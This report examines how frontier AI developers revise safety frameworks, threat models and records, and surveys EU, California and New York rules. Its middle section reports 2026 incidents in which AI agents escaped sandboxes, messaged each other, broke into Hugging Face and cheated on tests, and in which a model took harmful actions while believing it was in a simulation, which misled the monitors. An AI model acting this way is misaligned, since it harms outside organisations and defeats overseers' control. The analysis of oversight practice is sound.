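Developers argue that rules written in advance go out of date. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that detailed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. A company that could never revise its rules would keep running tests it knew to be poor, and would have a reason to promise very little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the related argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

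Critics reply that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A commitment to a safeguard is hardest to keep just before a launch, when the safeguard isn't ready and competitors are close behind, and that is when the company most needs to be bound by it. Loose standards can also spread if each company measures its risk against its rivals', because one company's weaker safeguards make the next company's look acceptable. The problem grows as legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

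Each side is right about some revisions. There is little reason to hold Anthropic to a provisional threshold from 2023 that it no longer believes in, but good reason to worry that it narrowed a security standard eight days before a launch. Even a full explanation doesn't show that a revision was justified. Stelling and colleagues single out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a change that came with extensive public reasoning, but that version also removed a promise to pause. People can use the published reasoning to argue about the decision, and they may conclude that it was wrong.

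Anthropic publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and says it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It would help if Anthropic applied the same principle to the policy itself.

A stricter version would let a company tighten a rule at once but apply a looser one only to models it hasn't begun to test. Anthropic could still have changed the insider footnote in May 2025, but it would have had to protect Opus 4 under the old footnote or delay the release. Waiting to apply the looser rule might occasionally keep a bad rule in force for a few months. An exception for emergencies would reduce this problem, provided the company logged each use and the name of the person who approved it.

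## Revisiting a threat model when events contradict it

Developers chose when to make most of the revisions in their change logs, but OpenAI and Anthropic had less choice in the summer of 2026. Both companies had tested AI models in environments they believed were cut off from the internet, and the models got into real organisations' computer systems. The companies then had to work out which of their tests and safety judgments had relied on that belief.

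### Review by calendar and by trigger

A developer can review a threat model on fixed dates or in response to events. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues disagreed about how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence, and not just the calendar, should prompt an update. If reviews happen only on fixed dates, the threat model goes out of date when things change quickly, and staff waste effort when nothing has changed. The table applies the triggers from Jackson and colleagues to the extortion case.

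| Trigger | In the extortion case | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable AI model | The developer trains a successor that is far more persuasive | A2 and A4 |
| A new kind of attack | Police find groups bribing employees instead of stealing logins | The list of steps |
| A new evaluation result | The 100-attempt test ends | A2 |
| A failed assumption | Specialists advertise at prices the group could afford | A3 |

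Anthropic's risk reports show the limits of revising a threat model only on a fixed schedule. The August 2026 report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic began looking for incidents in its own tests on 23 July. Under a strict cut-off, those incidents might not have appeared in a risk report until the next one in February 2027. Anthropic evidently didn't apply the cut-off that strictly, because it linked its higher rating for misalignment to disclosures made after 15 July.

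*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a review triggered by failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company saw these failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

But triggers work only if somebody notices them. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. A scheduled review could have caught it earlier if someone had to show every few months that the test environments were offline. Scheduled reviews also catch slow changes. If the extortion group made 2 per cent more attempts each month, no single month's increase would stand out. After a year it would be making about 254 attempts, and the expected number of successes would be 20.5 instead of 16.2.

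There can also be too many triggers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* relays a September report on how many incidents are under investigation, and no company could reopen a threat model for each one. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a proposal to derive triggers from the threat model before release and rank incidents by impact and urgency. The assumption log already contains a rough ranking. A warning sign for an assumption the threat model depends on heavily, such as A2, should reopen the entry at once, while one for A4 can usually wait for the next scheduled review.

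### From a warning sign to a reopened entry

The estimate in A2 depends on each of the ten attempts having run alone on a sealed practice network, an assumption that the developer in the extortion case never logged. Suppose the developer now adds it as A5, with the head of cyber testing as owner. The warning sign is any file or network traffic that the testers can't explain.

A month later, an engineer discovers that in the second successful attempt, the AI model had used notes left over from the first. The owner marks A5 as failed and looks up everything that relied on it. Without the contaminated attempt, the model succeeded once in nine tries, which is exactly the rate at which the developer's decision changes. The expected number of extortions falls from 16.2 to 15.0.

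| Item | Link to A5 | New status |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-attempt test | Direct | One success in nine, until the testers repeat it |
| A2, the one-in-five rate | Through the test | Reopened |
| The total of 16.2 | Through A2 | Provisionally 15.0 |
| Stronger safeguards | Through the total | Stay until the repeat |
| Other tests on the same network | Direct | Owner checks the transcripts |
| 6 extortions a year without AI | None | Unchanged |

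The other tests are the easiest to miss, because they may belong to a different threat model with different authors. Searching old documents for the word "sealed" won't find them if their authors assumed the network was sealed without writing it down. The records therefore need to list the results that depend on each assumption, as well as the assumptions behind each result.

The failure is also evidence about the AI model's ability. The model found and used information that nobody had given it, which is a useful skill for an intruder. If the developer only deleted the bad attempt, they would lower their estimate of the model's ability and ignore a reason to raise it.

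### How OpenAI missed its warning sign

OpenAI runs many tests in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can reach. In July 2026, during a very difficult hacking test, agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for a way to pass the test. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

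According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a message for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. The team repaired the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

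The late-May observation contradicted the assumption of isolation more than six weeks before the break-in, but it didn't lead to a review. In July, the responders repaired a broken service without establishing whether the sandboxes were still isolated. If the assumption had been logged with an owner, that person could have refused to restart the tests until someone had shown that the sandboxes were isolated again.

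This is easier to see in hindsight, and the May observation may have looked like a curiosity at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. There is little independent evidence about why this happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

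### Where the assumption was written down

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of anything, because the partner that built the tests had left the internet connected by mistake. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports this criticism, since Anthropic did not begin its search until two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

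At Anthropic, the assumption was written down only in the instructions to the AI model. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the prompts for all four incidents, including the one from January, told Claude it had no internet access. Nobody is responsible for a sentence in a prompt or has to produce evidence for it. The partner configured the environment, and Anthropic relied on the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely depended on this single layer of defence, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

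OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but testing covers only the weaknesses that testers can find, and the agents used some that nobody knew about. OpenAI also had tools that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests, so little else would have alerted it if the sandbox failed.

OpenAI's published policies mostly covered other situations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, only for models with Critical capability. It lists "undermining safeguards" only as a Research Category, without a finished threat model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. Neither document applied well to a research model in the middle of a test. Before July, neither company appears to have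 published an entry for isolation that named an owner and a warning sign.

### Tracing what relied on isolation

To check its current work, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. This is a good method because each workload stays paused until it is shown to be safe, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones are unsafe.

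A pause doesn't correct conclusions that people have already drawn, though. Most of the agents in the July test got the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring did not check how they got it. Scores from the affected runs may therefore overstate how well the model does the assigned task, while the break-in revealed abilities that the scores did not measure. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged a wider problem, which is that messages between agents can undermine the assumption that training and test samples are independent. Two successes may therefore amount to only one piece of evidence, as in the extortion case.

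Anthropic had to search past transcripts for incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, and found the January incident among them. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. The wider search found no further cases as serious.

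The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know it had happened when it rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its February 2026 risk report. Readers of that report should know that it was missing a relevant event, though this doesn't prove the rating wrong.

Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That undermines a second assumption, which more conclusions depend on. In a re-creation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the re-creation is a simulation. Still, it had rated the risk "very low" in the Opus 5 card of 24 July, so that card needs a note too.

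### What the companies changed

In its August statement on pacing development, OpenAI accepted that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. This moved part of the threat model from customers to the company's own laboratory. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie safety cases to deployment, but OpenAI wants them during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and safety reviews between stages.

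| Earlier assumption or practice | Replacement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a validated sandbox contains the model | Sandboxing alone is not enough. Models try to break out of it continuously, and frontier training has no live internet access |
| OpenAI: some tests run without monitoring | Monitoring for all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI: unclear rules on warnings | Rules on when to escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
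| Anthropic: the partner's configuration keeps Claude offline | Partners verify isolation before every evaluation and add other layers of defence |
| Anthropic: "You do not have internet access" | "You should not access the internet" |

The last change is small but useful if the environment turns out to be online. In that case the old sentence would be false and might lead the AI model to think that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise, while the new sentence would still apply.

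Each replacement assumption needs its own entry. On 20 September an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed. According to Tom's Hardware, the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A log would list OpenAI's correct assumption that it would notice an escape separately from its incorrect assumption that it could stop one automatically, which a drill could have tested.

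Relying on several layers of defence also means assuming that they will not fail for the same reason. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts afterwards, the same reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour.

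### Marking old assessments and keeping them

An assessment that relied on a failed assumption should keep its original text, with a dated note added at the top and beside the affected conclusion. The note should name the assumption and state whether the conclusion is still supported by other evidence, under review or withdrawn. For Anthropic's February rating, it could read: "This rating is under review because it does not take into account an incident from January 2026 that we found in August."

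OpenAI (2026) left the 21 July text of its first public statement on the Hugging Face attack online and added dated updates above it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that silently changing the claims would be a failure of public reporting, but that correcting them this way is not.

Anthropic corrected an interpretation as well as the facts. On 30 July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In the later assessment, the company restates this claim and withdraws it, explaining that it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs and now considers the reasoning biased.

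A correction in a new document may not reach people who are reading the old one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company retroactively changed a chemical and biological rating after discovering the gap, and calls the change "quiet". The correction appears in a new 186-page report, where someone who consults only the earlier assessment could easily miss it.

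Readers also need old versions to understand what other people wrote at the time. The letter from Rep. Casar's office gives April 2026 as the date of the earliest incident, which matched Anthropic's account when the office wrote it. If Anthropic had overwritten that account with the January date, the letter's date would look like a careless mistake. Readers also need the old text to judge whether a past decision was reasonable given what the company knew then.

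The raw records matter as much as the reports. Anthropic could search for incidents from months earlier only because it had kept the transcripts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. In October three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. These include preserving models and test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

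A developer with stored records can also test its new safeguards on the old failure. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The alert on 20 September is better evidence that the monitors work, because that escape was new.

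## What rules require, and how to check a record

Anthropic chose to keep its old test transcripts. The European Union, California and New York now have rules about what developers should write down, so developers have less choice about parts of the record. Readers still have to check a record for themselves, because the rules leave gaps and the public sees only some of what developers write.

### The EU Code of Practice

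The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code written by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models.

Under Measure 1.3, a company that updates its safety framework must add a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. This applies to every update, even minor ones. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be, so a single vague phrase might be enough. At least once a year, the company must also check whether it followed its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

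Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A risk tier is similar to a capability threshold. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to justify the estimate and include the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. These forecasts are easier to check than most claims about AI risk, because a reader can compare the predicted date with what happened.

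The requirements for risk estimates are looser. Measure 3.3 requires companies to model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on scenarios they have developed. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, but the Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate". If the Code applied to the extortion case, the developer could write "moderate" instead of 16.2 successful extortions a year. Measure 3.4 also doesn't require a separate statement of confidence.

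The most detailed document is the model report, which a company prepares under Commitment 7 before it puts a model on the market. It goes to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, and has to include:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
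- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The conditions in the first item work like the warning signs in an assumption log. If one of them occurs, the company has to update the report and explain the change in a changelog. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update. Even without such an event, a company generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

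Random samples are useful because the company can't pick the most flattering ones. Five will probably reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If an AI model cheated in one run in five, the chance of seeing it in at least one of five samples would be about 67 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if it cheated in one run in 50. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Two parts of a good record are missing from the list or incomplete. The assumptions in the model report concern how people will use the model, so a company could leave out the assumption that its test environments are cut off from the internet. The list includes outside evaluators' reports but not objections from the company's own staff, and the Code mentions the freedom to challenge decisions only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

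Under Measure 10.1, companies keep descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They keep incident records for at least five years. They also have to keep track of their key decisions, but they can store these records in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks. That saves work, but a compilation made years later may be incomplete. The Code warns of a similar problem with incidents, where the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of one.

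METR (2025) drafted an example framework for companies that follow the Code, with separate headings for record keeping, the events that trigger a reassessment, and the changelog.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies mainly to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

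If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to show the old wording, and the law doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. Replacing "will" with "may" in one sentence could be material, but the company is the first to decide whether it is.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. If it redacts anything, it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

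SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The extortion case falls outside this definition because each extortion is a separate incident against a mid-sized company. The part of the definition that mentions extortion also covers only what an AI model does without meaningful human oversight, and people run this scheme. The developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to assess or record this threat.

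New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's law, contains the same 30-day rule for justifying changes. New York is stricter in some respects, such as requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that New York's financial regulator has broad power to make further rules. The regulator might use that power to specify what a justification has to contain.

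The firm warns that the federal government could challenge both laws, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### Which duties bind, and what the public can see

| Source of the duty | Status | Main records | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding | Changelogs, forecasts, risk estimates, model reports | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
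| California, SB 53 | Binding | Framework, justifications for material changes, summaries of risk assessments | All of these, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| Anthropic's policy | The company's own commitment | Risk reports: how it chose its threat models, what they are, test results and safeguards for each model, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it | A redacted version |

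The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Code may still influence them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

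A voluntary promise can also become binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. A company might instead keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI already has two frameworks, and whether California could enforce a promise that appears in only one of them may depend on which document counts as its framework under the law.

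Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A dated record of assumptions and evidence would help a company show that a mistaken statement was reasonable at the time. But an employee's recorded objection could help the state show that it was unreasonable, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to leave objections out of the record.

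artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's income. The largest developers would hardly notice it, so they may care more about the publicity.

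Regulators see much more than the public. The AI Office receives model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. California and New York receive summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, so outsiders will still depend on the companies for detailed accounts of events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

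### A reader's check

Few readers have time to check a whole risk report. A reader with an hour will usually learn more by choosing one conclusion and following it to its source than by skimming everything. These ten questions are in the order in which it makes sense to ask them:

1. What exactly is the conclusion? Copy out the sentence, including which models and what period it covers.
2. How likely do the authors think the harm is, and how good do they think their evidence is? Look for a number or a named scale, and for a separate statement of confidence.
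3. Which assumptions would change the conclusion if they were false? Include any that the authors didn't write down.
4. Where does the weakest of these assumptions come from? Follow the citations back to whoever ran the test or saw the event.
5. What are the raw numbers? Note the number of attempts, the model version, the conditions and what nobody tested.
6. What result would have led the authors to the opposite conclusion? Check whether they decided this before they ran the test.
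7. Who disagreed, and how did the authors reply? Look for outside reviews as well as objections in the document itself.
8. What is missing? Look for redactions and for attackers, steps or kinds of harm that the threat model ignores.
9. What has changed since the previous version? Compare the two texts directly, because a summary of changes may leave something out.
10. What would make the authors reopen the conclusion, and has it already happened? Search for incidents and new models since the publication date.

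Checking a summary against its source can expose a mistake within minutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes New York's fines as "starting at $1 million" for an initial violation, but in the New York State Senate's text, $1 million is the maximum for a first violation.

### The check applied to an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is good to practise on because METR reviewed its section on automated research, so readers can compare their answers with METR's. The section concludes that there is a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. This wording makes the scope clear but doesn't include a probability.

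The argument openly depends on the assumption that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It also depends on a less obvious assumption, that partial automation of AI research isn't dangerous. METR challenged this second assumption, and a reader could find it by asking what would have to be true for the argument to work.

The main evidence for the first assumption was the survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic contacted the five who gave worrying answers and then reinterpreted those answers, which suggests it had not decided beforehand how many such answers would be too many. The lowest available answer was so broad that readers cannot tell how confident the other employees were.

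A reader looking for dissent will find METR, which criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so readers of the public version may not have everything METR saw.

Comparing versions of Anthropic's policy shows that Anthropic removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher without logging the change, two weeks after writing that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out. A reader would want to know why Anthropic removed this particular threshold, though the removal doesn't show that the February conclusion was wrong.

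The last step is to check whether the conclusion is still current. The February conclusion did not cover the more capable models Anthropic had by August, so anyone assessing those models has to start again with the August report. The conclusion still holds for Opus 4.6, but mainly because of METR's evidence, not the survey.

### When documentation becomes a ritual

A company could answer all ten questions and still learn nothing about the danger. People who fill in a document because a rule requires it may stop thinking about what the document is for. The best-known example comes from British military aviation.

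On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated the loss for the government. *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 report, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and that the crew's deaths had been avoidable.

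According to Haddon-Cave, the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise with a foregone conclusion. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", but presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off.

The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway was a load-bearing assumption. Like the American agencies' belief that Iraq had kept its weapons, it kept people from looking hard for evidence against it. Developers could fall into the same habit after several releases without a catastrophe, especially if each new system card starts from the text of the last one. An outside reviewer offers some protection, but QinetiQ's approval shows that reviewers can fall into the habit too.

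Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who operate a system do much of the work instead of leaving it to outside consultants. He also called for an independent regulator of military airworthiness, which the government created in 2010.

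The new name would probably achieve little by itself, because people can fill in a risk case just as mechanically. The advice to keep documents short and proportionate is more useful, and it counts against some of the record keeping recommended for the extortion case. If the developer demands a full evidence entry, a dissent entry and a review date for every assumption, its staff may give A4, which doesn't affect the decision, as much attention as A2, which does. A single line would be enough for A4, and staff could use the time saved to repeat the ten-attempt test behind A2.

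Legal duties may make the problem worse. California's attorney general can easily check whether a company published a justification within 30 days, but proving that the justification was thoughtless would be much harder. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to produce the document on time than to think hard about it. Regulators could counter this by choosing a few conclusions at random and asking the employees who wrote them to explain the evidence in person. Someone who had only copied the text from the previous report would struggle to answer.

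Even a badly made record can be useful to a reader who knows what to look for. The Nimrod's record listed its open and unclassified hazards before the aircraft was lost, so anyone who asked what was still unresolved could have found them.
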